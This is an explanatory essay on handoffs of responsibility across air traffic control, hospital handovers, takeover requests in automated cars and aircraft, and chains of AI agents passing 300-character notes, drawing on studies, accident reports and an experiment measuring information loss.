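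The FAA has revised the procedure as problems came up. Its *Document Change Proposal/Briefing Sheet* (2011) added the item on radio contact after controllers lost communication with several aircraft. In its more recent *Explanation of Changes*, the FAA tells controllers to keep the checklist on display throughout the briefing.

In the last stage, the sender stays to watch, so a controller can see what the newcomer does. Hospital wards usually have no equivalent. The night nurse can repeat the plan correctly and still pick up the wrong drug chart after the day nurse has left.

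In practice, the outgoing controller usually stays for less than 30 seconds, according to Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough (2008), in *En Route Operational Errors*. They analysed 1,965 cases from 2001 to 2004 in which a controller's mistake brought aircraft closer together than the rules allow. More of these happened in the first ten minutes after a controller took over than in any later ten-minute period. This may be partly because every controller's turn has a first ten minutes, while many turns end before the sixtieth. Bailey and colleagues note that an earlier team found a similar pattern but couldn't tell how much of it this explained, because they didn't know the average time controllers spent at a position.

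Investigators blamed the relief briefing for 455 of the errors but gave useful details for only 37. Of the errors in the first ten minutes, they attributed nine to information that the incoming controller had received but not used, and five to an incomplete briefing. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a complete briefing isn't enough. They also suggest that an outgoing controller who stayed for a few minutes might catch some mistakes that one who stayed for thirty seconds would miss, though the study didn't test this.

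Some handoffs pass on only part of the job. When air traffic builds up, a supervisor may split the airspace between two controllers. Bailey and colleagues found that these splits were often late and rushed because the first controller was already overloaded. The first controller keeps working after the split, so the two have to agree on who is responsible for each aircraft.

### A handoff in one word

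The controllers' procedure also tells both people that a handoff is happening. In a hospital, they may not notice. Cooper and Kamdar (2010), in *Tacit Handover, Overt Mishap*, discuss a case that AHRQ published. (Jeffrey Cooper also led the early interviews with anaesthetists about changes of staff.)

A 61-year-old man had a spinal drain, a thin tube that takes fluid from around the spinal cord, after surgery on his aorta. When an anaesthetist tried to pull it out, it only stretched. A neurosurgeon advised trying again the next day under general anaesthesia, which might relax the patient's back muscles, and both doctors wrote this in the chart. The next morning, all five anaesthetists on duty discussed the plan.

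Other operations ran late and delayed the case until the end of the day. By then the anaesthetist on call for the night had arrived, and she didn't know about the plan. She saw "Spinal Drain Removal" on the schedule, a procedure she had experience with, and asked the head anaesthetist whether she could "take care of the spinal drain case." He said yes. She didn't read the chart, and she tried to pull the drain out while the patient was awake. The drain broke, and the neurosurgeon had to surgically remove a piece left in the patient's spine. The patient suffered no major harm.

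Both doctors would have agreed that she was now responsible for the case. But her question sounded like an offer of help, and he answered it as one. If she had said, "I'm taking over the spinal drain patient from you," he would have had more reason to think about what she needed to know. Five colleagues knew the plan and it was in the chart, but it didn't reach her.

Cooper and Kamdar point out that the schedule held a clue, because doctors don't usually remove spinal drains in an operating theatre. They also note that an experienced doctor may be embarrassed to ask why a simple job is on the list. A question that everyone asks every time avoids that embarrassment, and they recommend that every receiver ask one that begins, "Is there anything unusual I need to know about this patient or procedure".

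### When the receiver disagrees

Doctors in different departments sometimes argue over which of them should take a patient, whereas a night nurse taking over a shift can't decline a patient because he thinks she belongs on another ward. Hilligoss and Cohen (2012) argue in *The Unappreciated Challenges of Between-Unit Handoffs* that research has treated all handoffs as one kind of activity, and so has overlooked the negotiation and coordination that a move between departments requires. Their main example is the admission of a patient from the emergency department. According to a summary in Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, emergency doctors often have to "sell" a patient to the department they want to take him. The newsletter adds that a senior emergency doctor may be negotiating with a much more junior doctor.

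Kanjee, Beltran and colleagues (2021), in *Friction by Definition*, asked 35 doctors at a Boston teaching hospital what these arguments were about. Emergency doctors sent a written handoff through a computer system, and the medical team asked for a telephone discussion for 14.4% of admissions. The teams disagreed about whether the patient needed to be in hospital, whether the patient should go to an ordinary ward or intensive care, and whether the emergency department should do more tests first.

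Each side had a reasonable case, because the ward doctors knew better what their ward could manage and the emergency doctors had at least examined the patient. Some emergency doctors suspected that a request for more tests near the end of a shift was a way to leave the work to the next doctor. The ward doctors admitted that this happened but said it was rare. A request to talk also sounded like criticism, so some emergency doctors were defensive before the conversation began.

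Having to persuade the receiver can also distort the information. Emergency doctors told Kanjee and colleagues that an admission was sometimes easier to arrange if they gave a diagnosis, even a doubtful one. Ward doctors understood this but wanted to know how doubtful the diagnosis was. A ward doctor who reads "pneumonia" without being told it is doubtful may stop looking for other causes.

Some hospitals avoid arguments over who takes a patient by not letting the receiving team refuse. In *Cooperation and conflict in intra‐hospital transfers*, an emergency doctor called the process "pretty smooth sailing" because the wards could not turn patients away. A ward doctor in the same study complained that patients went to the wrong service. For example, urology would decline a patient with kidney stones because he also had bad lungs, and the emergency department would then book him to general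 medicine. The rule quickly settles who is responsible for the patient, but the receiving team still needs a way to raise safety concerns.

### Patients waiting between two teams

Even when both departments agree, the patient may wait hours for a bed. Hilligoss and Cohen observe that responsibility is often only partly transferred during this wait. The emergency team has made its decision and may regard the patient as the ward's, while the ward team may be waiting for the patient to arrive.

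In Boston, ward doctors normally didn't examine patients until they reached the ward, and emergency doctors had to cover many waiting patients they had never seen. After a shift change, there might be no doctor on duty who had examined a particular patient. If she got better and no longer needed admission, the covering doctor would find it hard to overturn a colleague's decision to admit her.

A time target for assigning patients can make their wait worse. At the hospital in *Cooperation and conflict*, bed managers had a four-hour target, and one described getting calls at three hours and 50 minutes. Another participant said that patients who came through at the four-hour mark had sometimes had "nothing ordered or no evaluation for hours before that". Delay matters most for patients who can deteriorate quickly, such as those with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the review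 *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, staff blamed late transfers on a shortage of beds and of people to move patients.

*Navigating care transitions* (Hilligoss and Vogus, 2014) found that doctors' workarounds for these gaps took a lot of time. There is also little agreement on a better system, according to *Improving interunit transitions of care between emergency physicians and hospital medicine physicians* (Beach, Cheung and colleagues). At a minimum, the two teams could agree on an event that transfers responsibility, such as the patient's arrival on the ward, and on who answers the nurse's calls until then.

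### What the receiver takes on

Whoever accepts a patient takes responsibility for what happens next, but not the blame for everything that has already happened. If the day nurse was wrong to leave out the six o'clock dose, she is accountable for that decision, but the night nurse is responsible for questioning it if it looks wrong to him.

In one of the air traffic errors, a controller forgot to transfer the radar identification of an aircraft, and so left it out of his briefing to the controller taking over a combined piece of airspace. Thirty-one minutes after the handover, that aircraft and another came too close together. The new controller was by then responsible for keeping them apart, although his predecessor had made the omission. Similarly, SPHAIR warns student pilots that handing over the flight controls does not transfer command of the aircraft.

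Handoffs are likely to go badly when people confuse responsibility for the work from now on with accountability for past decisions. A receiver who expects to be blamed for old mistakes has a reason to delay taking over, and a sender who thinks her accountability ends at the handoff has less reason to mention a decision she regrets.

The receiver also needs the authority and the means to do the job. The night nurse can't decide by himself to restart warfarin, so he needs a doctor who will answer the phone. In *Solutions for improved hospital-wide patient flows*, which is based on interviews at leading hospitals, staff said that whoever is in charge of transfers needs a strong mandate. Without one, that person can only relay disagreements, not settle them. In a training aircraft, the instructor has full authority but may lack the means, because a frightened student who won't let go of the controls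 can be what the FAA calls "incredibly strong". When an AI agent stops and calls a person for help, that person also needs both authority and means.

### A short procedure

A sender and receiver can settle most of this in under a minute. Nobody has tested these four steps as a set, but they need no equipment and work between departments as well as between shifts.

1. **Name the owner.** The sender names one person, not a team: "You're looking after her now, and that includes looking up the result at nine." The receiver says that he accepts.
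2. **Fix the time.** Responsibility passes at seven o'clock, or when the patient reaches the ward. Until then, and for as long as the receiver hasn't answered, it stays with the sender.
3. **List what the sender is keeping.** If the day nurse has promised to ring the patient's daughter before she leaves, she says so, and tells the night nurse when she has done it.
4. **Name the person to call if the receiver can't accept.** He may be overloaded, lack the authority or think that the patient belongs elsewhere. That person decides who takes the patient, and the sender stays responsible until the new owner accepts.

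## Returning control from an automated vehicle or aircraft to a person

A nurse can keep caring for a patient until a colleague agrees to take over. But an automated car at motorway speed may be ten seconds away from roadworks it can't handle, and the person who has to take over may be watching a film. The driver has no time to ask questions, so engineers have to decide in advance how much warning to give and what the car does if nobody responds.

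### When a driver may look away

SAE International, a standards body, divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The difficult handoffs happen at levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in whenever the car makes a mistake. At level 3, called conditional automation, the driver may look away and do something else, but must take back control when the car issues a takeover request. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop in the conditions its makers designed it for, so nobody has to take over, and a level 5 car could do this anywhere.

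The levels describe the driver's job more than the car's abilities. Two Mercedes-Benz systems show this, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶*, 2026). Drive Pilot was level 3, although it worked only in slow motorway traffic, in daylight and good weather. The driver could watch videos, and Mercedes took responsibility for any crash. Its replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, can turn at junctions and respond to traffic lights in a city, but it is only level 2 because the driver must keep watching and remains responsible.

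The driver of a level 2 car may get no takeover request. If the car's sensors miss a stopped lorry, no alarm sounds, and the driver has to notice the lorry and realise that the car isn't slowing down.

### From the alarm to steady steering

Suppose a level 3 car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) while its driver reads messages on her phone, and an alarm sounds. She has to notice it, look up and work out what the traffic is doing. She also has to put her hands on the wheel and her feet on the pedals, then steer or brake until the car is steady. Some of these steps overlap. For example, she can reach for the wheel while still working out what the traffic is doing.

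*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines takeover time as the time from a request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver intervenes. Many experimenters count an intervention once the steering wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved 10% of the way down. The time budget is the time from the request until the automation reaches its limit, for example because the car would hit something or the lane markings end.

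Takeover time ends at the driver's first action, which may come before she has any situation awareness, that is, before she knows what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Reaching for the wheel is a familiar movement and needs very little of this knowledge. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, mentions two studies in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet ready hardly changed from one situation to another. Understanding the traffic takes longer when there is more of it. The driver has to see the obstacle ahead, check whether a car is coming up in the next lane and judge whether there is room to pull out. If she swerves after two seconds without checking the next lane, her takeover time is short, but she may hit another car.

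*Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review of 34 experiments, lists 23 factors that influence how drivers regain awareness of the situation. They fall into four groups: the system and the driving task, the situation on the road, the individual driver, and what the driver was doing before the request to take over. Because there are so many influences, an awareness score from one experiment is hard to apply to another.

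Drivers may also need more than awareness. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, had 57 people take over a simulated car nine times each, in three densities of traffic and with three versions of a memory task. The alarm sounded seven seconds before the car would have run into a crash ahead. Drivers with better situation awareness reacted faster, especially in their first, almost reflexive responses. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, which is the driver's ability minus the demands of the situation. The team measured awareness and spare capacity partly from eye movements and partly from questionnaires after each takeover. A driver who has just steered smoothly around a crash may well report having had capacity to spare, so the link between spare capacity and takeover quality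 is probably somewhat weaker than it looks.

### What 129 studies measured

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one fast experiment, drivers braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds. In the slowest, they had a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it. The standard deviation of the averages was 1.45 seconds, which does not measure the spread between individual drivers.

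The most useful results come from studies that tested two conditions and kept everything else the same. For each comparison, Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences across studies.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | 6 or more |
| Handheld device instead of none | +1.33 s | 6 or more |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s | 6 or more |
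| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | 6 or more |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | 6 or more |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s | 5 or fewer |
| Sound instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s | 5 or fewer |
| Vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s | 5 or fewer |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s | 5 or fewer |

In the first row, a longer time budget made drivers slower to take over. A driver with time to spare can check her mirrors and adjust her seat before she takes the wheel, while one about to hit something brakes at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise engineers not to aim for short takeover times as such. A short average may only mean that the experimenters put people in frightening situations.

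A phone slows drivers partly because they have to put it down. In one experiment by Zhang and others, moving the arms from the task to the steering wheel took longer than registering the request. The size of the delay is less certain than its direction. A statistical model of all 520 averages estimates that an urgent takeover in a level 3 car, with a sound alert and a visual task, takes 2.15 seconds if the driver's hands are free and 2.71 seconds if the driver is holding a device. This difference of about half a second is well below the 1.33 seconds in the table. The model's estimate of the benefit of a sound alert is also smaller than the table's, at about half a second.

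Age had no consistent effect, even though some studies compared people aged about 20 with people aged about 70. Older drivers may react more slowly but also be more cautious, and so take over as soon as they can.

A later meta-regression of 51 studies also found that drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time to do so, by 1.8% for each extra second of time budget. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, it linked heavier traffic with shorter takeover times and urgent requests with longer ones. Zhang's results are more convincing on both points because they come from comparisons within studies, which keep the drivers, the simulator and the instructions the same. The two teams may also have defined "urgent" differently. Zhang and colleagues studied only takeover time, but the later analysis also linked shorter times with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and somewhat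 more crashes.

### How many seconds are enough

Most drivers take over within a few seconds, but a few take much longer. The slowest drivers are the ones at risk, so the average takeover time can't show whether a handoff is safe.

A lognormal distribution has this shape. It means that the logarithms of the times follow a normal bell curve. If the median is *m*, the standard deviation of the logarithms is *σ*, and *z* is the number of standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve, the takeover time at that point is

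*T* = *m* · e^(*σz*).

Suppose the median is 2.5 seconds and *σ* is 0.5. One driver in a hundred lies beyond *z* = 2.33, so that driver needs 2.5 × e^(1.16), or about 8 seconds. At 30 metres a second, the car travels this far before the driver does anything:

| Driver | Takeover time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.5 s | 75 m |
| Slowest 1 in 10 | 4.7 s or more | 142 m or more |
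| Slowest 1 in 100 | 8.0 s or more | 240 m or more |
| Slowest 1 in 1,000 | 11.7 s or more | 352 m or more |

These numbers are illustrative but plausible. In 28 experimental conditions that Liang and colleagues list, the standard deviation between drivers ranged from about 26% to 61% of the mean, which corresponds to a *σ* of roughly 0.26 to 0.56. With a *σ* of 0.4, the slowest driver in a hundred would need 6.3 seconds instead of 8. The last row is the least reliable because few experiments have enough participants to show what happens to one driver in a thousand. The curve also doesn't apply to drivers who have fallen asleep.

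Seven seconds is a common time budget in experiments. In the example, about one driver in 50 would still not have touched the controls by then. The studies in the review recommend between 5 and 15 seconds, partly because they had different aims. One team judged ten seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover, while another found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. The suitable time also depends on speed, and one team considered seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

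In the published version of the review (2026), Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the time budget rises above what the driver needs, then worsen if it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who sees nothing wrong for half a minute after an alarm may take it for a false one. They propose that the car predict the driver's takeover time and add a buffer. This would be sensible for a planned handoff, such as a motorway exit. But when something unexpected appears, the available time depends on how far ahead the sensors can detect it. At 30 metres a second, they would have to detect a stationary obstacle 300 metres ahead to give the driver ten seconds.

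### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for approving cars with automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways while the driver does something else. UNECE is the UN body that agrees international vehicle standards. The original rules allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

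The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, the car must start a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before doing so, unless there is a severe fault. In the lognormal example, about one driver in 360 would still have done nothing by then.

Those ten seconds differ from the time budget in most experiments, where the simulated car usually hits an obstacle when the time runs out. A car that meets the regulation must keep driving while it waits for the driver, and brake by itself if a collision is imminent. A driver who needs twelve seconds should therefore end up in a car that is slowing down, provided that its sensors have detected the danger. The minimum-risk manoeuvre normally aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that limit,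 stopping from 30 metres per second takes at least 7.5 seconds and 112 metres.

### Helping the driver back

Sound and vibration work better than a dashboard light because a driver watching a film can miss the light. Combining signals also covers more cases, such as a driver wearing headphones. UNECE Regulation 157 requires built-in screens to stop showing other content as soon as the car issues a takeover request. But the car can't do this to a handheld phone, and Zhang and colleagues recommend forbidding handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent.

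When a handoff is predictable, the car can give notice in stages. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which 32 people had to take over before a motorway exit. Some requests came as a single alert, while others came in three stages: information, a warning and a command to take over. With the staged requests, drivers looked at the road sooner, took over faster, were better prepared and reported a lower mental workload. Women and drivers who waited until the final command benefited most. The result applies to exits and other limits that can be predicted well ahead, but not to sudden hazards, such as a tyre in the road, that leave no time for three stages.

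How a driver switches off the automation also affects how quickly and safely they take over. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, asked 30 people to take over by pressing a pedal, pressing a button or turning the wheel. On the last run, two crashed cars came into view five seconds ahead. The pedals were generally fastest and safest, while the button was slowest and left the smallest margin before a collision. Pressing the brake ends the automation and slows the car in one movement, whereas a driver who presses a button still has to brake. Only ten people tried each method in the emergency, so the ranking needs testing with more people.

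Cars can also monitor the driver. Under Regulation 157, the car must check that the driver is in the seat, is wearing a seat belt and is still available, using signs such as blinking or head movements. If it finds too few, it warns the driver, then issues a takeover request. These checks should detect a driver who has fallen asleep, but they can't establish that a driver who is awake will understand the traffic when she looks up.

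### How far simulator results carry over to roads

Only five of Zhang's 129 studies used a real car. Simulators could distort the results in either direction: people may react more slowly because nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash, or faster because they know the experimenters want them to take over at some point. In 92 of the studies, each person took part in more than one condition, so many of the results came from people who had just practiced, and practice shortened takeover times by about a second. In the experiment with the memory tasks, the alarm sounded within a minute of the start of every drive. A driver who is an hour into a film and hasn't had to take over for a month would probably be slower.

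Some studies also left out people who never reacted before the simulated collision, which lowers the average by removing the worst cases.

Takeover times look shorter in real cars than in simulators. Favarò and colleagues gathered 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall mean of 1.14 seconds. But these drivers were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so they were more like people supervising a level 2 system than commuters reading the news. Zhang and colleagues expect the direction of an effect to carry over from simulators to roads more reliably than its size. Holding a phone very probably delays a real takeover too, but an engineer shouldn't base a time budget on the number of seconds measured in a simulator.

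### A supervisor who was not watching

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

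The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then switched between several categories, including bicycle. With each switch it discarded its record of her previous movements, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The alert for the supervisor sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, leaving far less time than the shortest average takeover time in Zhang's data.

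The alert was useless, and only a supervisor who was already watching the road could have prevented the crash. The actual supervisor had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed, and it identified the supervisor's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

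It also criticised Uber for doing little to keep its supervisors alert. The company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera pointed at the supervisor, but Uber rarely checked the recordings. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it wouldn't interfere with Uber's own system. People who spend hours alone watching a machine that rarely makes mistakes tend to get bored and look at something else.

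The Tempe supervisor's lapse was not unusual, and ordinary drivers have the same trouble. In 2024, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system. It reviewed 956 crashes and found that in 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to react. These figures don't show whether people using Autopilot crashed more often than other drivers, because they don't include how far people drove with it on.

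### A crew without a clear picture

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected, so the co-pilots had to take over.

One co-pilot said almost at once that he had the controls. This was the correct announcement, and a very fast takeover by the standards of the driving experiments. He then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

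The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, explains in its final report (2012) why the crew struggled to work out what was wrong. The autopilot's disconnection surprised them, and the display showed no message stating directly that the airspeed readings were unreliable. A system that normally prevents a stall had stopped working when the readings failed. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. Later, the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated it as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was correct, the measured speed became valid and the warning started again. A crew that had lost track of the situation could have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake.

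The crew also lacked the practice that makes a takeover faster and better. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

More warning would have helped in Tempe only if it had made the supervisor look up. The co-pilots on Flight 447 were paying attention and, for about the first minute, still had enough height and time to recover, but they needed to know what had failed and what to do about it. A takeover request in a car could also include the reason, for example "lane closed ahead, move left". Zhang and colleagues found that requests indicating where the hazard is don't make drivers take over faster. They may still help drivers steer the right way, which average takeover time doesn't measure.

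### Whether a car should depend on a handoff

Supporters of conditional automation argue that a handoff is acceptable if the driver has enough time to take over and the car can stop safely if she doesn't. UN Regulation 157 follows this reasoning. It lets drivers do other things in a traffic jam, and it lets manufacturers sell automated driving before a car can drive itself everywhere.

Opponents think that no car should rely on someone it has invited to stop paying attention. John Krafcik, then head of the driverless-car company Waymo, told reporters in 2017 why the company had given up on a motorway system that needed handoffs. During tests when it was still part of Google, cameras had caught employees napping behind the wheel. Waymo built cars that need no driver instead. (They sometimes ask remote staff for help, but the car must remain safe while it waits.)

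The dispute is largely about how safe the automatic stop is. A car can stop in its lane in a crawling traffic jam without much danger, but a stationary car in the middle lane of a fast motorway at night could cause the kind of crash the manoeuvre is meant to prevent. If the stop is safe wherever the system works, the car is close to level 4, and the takeover request is mainly a convenience. If it isn't, safety depends on how quickly the slowest drivers take over, and no time budget is long enough for one who is asleep. On this reasoning, level 3 becomes harder to defend as speeds rise towards 130 km/h.

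The low-speed version hasn't sold well. Mercedes originally limited Drive Pilot to 64 km/h in the United States. It later raised the limit in Germany to 95 km/h, but S&P Global (2026) notes that conditions and geography still restricted the system's use. According to 凤凰网, Drive Pilot cost between €5,000 and €9,000 in Germany and $2,500 a year in the United States. Mercedes left it out of the new S-Class in January 2026 and then the revised EQS. Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that this removed the only system in private cars in the United States that let drivers look away from the road.

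BMW has also dropped level 3. In *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, Padeanu (2026) reports that the latest 7 Series comes without it because of weak demand, although development continues. BMW had postponed level 3 in 2021 over safety concerns (Fortune, 2021) before introducing a system in the 7 Series. Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its own system in 2025.

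The reasons Mercedes and BMW gave for these decisions in 2026 were about usefulness and demand, so the decisions are little evidence of whether the handoffs were safe. Reports differ on what Mercedes will do next. WardsAuto described plans for a level 3 system that would work at up to 81 miles an hour (130 km/h), but in November the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said it intended to skip level 3 and go straight to level 4, which he doesn't expect in mass-produced cars until after 2030. Volkswagen is still pursuing conditional automation in China. Lambert (2026) reports in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* that the company has begun level 3 tests in Hefei and hopes to deliver cars to customers in 2027.

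## Passing work from one AI agent to another

An AI agent that takes over from another usually has more time than a driver does. It can read hundreds of pages before starting if somebody gives it the full record, but it usually gets a note instead. On a long job, each agent writes a note for the next, so what one agent learned may pass through a chain of notes.

For almost a century, psychologists have studied how information changes as it passes from one person to the next. In experiments that Frederic Bartlett described in *Remembering* (1932), one person read a story and wrote it down from memory, a second person did the same with that version, and so on. The story got shorter, and unfamiliar details dropped out or turned into familiar ones.

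In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish mathematically modeled this drift, which researchers call iterated learning. In their model, all the learners start with the same expectations, and each one sees only what the previous learner produced. Suppose they all start out 90% sure that a red light means stop, but on a particular machine it means ready. The first learner may work this out, but after enough handoffs about nine learners in ten will believe that red means stop, whatever the first one saw.

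A chain can still make progress if each person also learns something new. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) had 80 people, in ten chains of eight, play ten unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives per game, then edited the message they had received and passed it on. The first players completed almost 20 levels in all, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more. In most games, the chains got as far as people who had played alone with unlimited lives, and used about as many lives.

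### Eight agents against one

Liu adapted this design for language models, using 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One world shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move first. If three moves go by without success, everything stops. None of these rules appear on the screen, and the agent doesn't know the goal. It types short commands and sees what changes.

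Each attempt, called a life, earns between zero and five marks, with the fifth for reaching the goal. The objects have invented names, so a model can't rely on what it learned in training. Because every life also has a new layout and new starting values, an agent can help the next one by passing on a rule, but not by passing on a winning sequence of moves.

Each world's rules fit into a note of 300 characters, or about 50 words. As a check, Liu wrote such a note for every world. With these notes, the weakest model in the study reached the goal in 96% of its lives, compared with under 1% without them. A low score therefore means an agent lacked knowledge, not that it played badly.

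The main comparison was between a single agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history, and a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain received only a note of up to 300 characters from the one before. The table gives average marks over the last four lives.

| Model | Single life, no information | Chain of eight agents | One agent, eight lives | Share of learning lost | Chain's last life matches the single agent's life number |
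|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% | 3.0 |

The share lost is the gap between the single agent and the chain, divided by the amount the single agent learned. For GPT-6.1 Sol, that is (4.41 − 3.77) / (4.41 − 1.96), or 26%.

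All six models did worse in the chain than as a single agent. Four of the six chains ended at the level the single agent had reached after about four lives. They were still improving at the end, though, because each agent added its own evidence, unlike the learners in Griffiths and Kalish's model.

The loss was greatest in worlds that a model could only just learn. GPT-6.1 Sol's chain lost almost nothing (0.03 marks) in the 13 worlds that the model solved alone within two lives, but a full mark in the 23 that it solved after the fourth life or never. Weaker models lost less in the hardest worlds, but only because they had learned little there. A better model will therefore probably still lose information, but on harder problems.

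### Where the loss comes from

A chain differs from a single agent in three ways: the agent changes, the note is short, and each writer works from the previous note. To separate these effects, Liu ran two more chains. In one, each new agent received the complete record of all earlier lives. In the other, each agent still played from a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the complete record first.

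Let *M* be the single agent's score, *F* the score of the chain with the full record, *C* the score of the chain whose notes came from the record, and *R* the score of the ordinary chain. Then the total loss is

*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*).

The three terms are the losses from changing the agent, from compressing once and from compressing repeatedly. On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, the scores were *M* = 4.24, *F* = 4.29, *C* = 3.47 and *R* = 1.65. Liu repeated the analysis for two other models, each on the ten worlds where that model lost most.

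| Model | Total loss | Changing the agent | One compression | Repeated compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Changing the agent caused little or no loss. GPT-6 Astra's new agents did slightly better than the agent that had worked on the task from the start, perhaps because they were less committed to its early guesses. Repeated compression caused 70% of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss and 82% of GPT-6 Astra's, but only 40% of GPT-5.6 Terra's. Terra was also worse at summarising a full record.

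These ten worlds probably exaggerate the benefit of the record, because Liu picked them for their large losses. Some of those losses must have been bad luck in the ordinary chain, so almost any other chain would have looked better by comparison. Over all 56 worlds, writing from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or about 60%. The confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 0.64 marks, so the benefit is real but its size is uncertain.

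The record helps because some rules only become visible when several lives are compared. Suppose an agent succeeds with the dials at 2 and 5 while the lamps are dim and blinking. A later agent succeeds with the dials at 2 and 1 while the lamps are dim and off. Someone who can see both lives may notice that a dim lamp means 2. But the first agent had no reason to think the lamps mattered, so it left them out of its note, and the second agent can't make the comparison.

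Liu tested this explanation by checking the notes fact by fact. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes had a fact right, the next note kept it 89% of the time, but when a fact was missing, the next note supplied it only 14% of the time. The chain kept conclusions well but was bad at reaching new ones. The doctors in Bhabra's chain, by contrast, had all the facts at the start and only needed to keep them.

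Changing the writer's instructions barely helped, and no instruction can restore an observation that the writer never saw. On the ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's chain scored 1.65 with the plain request, 1.98 when Liu asked each writer to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when Liu asked for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open.

Raising the limit to 1,500 characters helped much more. The ordinary chain then scored 3.83, slightly above the chain that wrote 300-character notes from the full record. Doubling the limit to 3,000 characters brought no further gain. So Liu's claim that the limit is not the real constraint needs qualifying. Although an agent that knows the rules can fit them into 300 characters, one that hasn't worked them out yet needs room for observations that a later agent might explain.

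### How far invented worlds resemble real work

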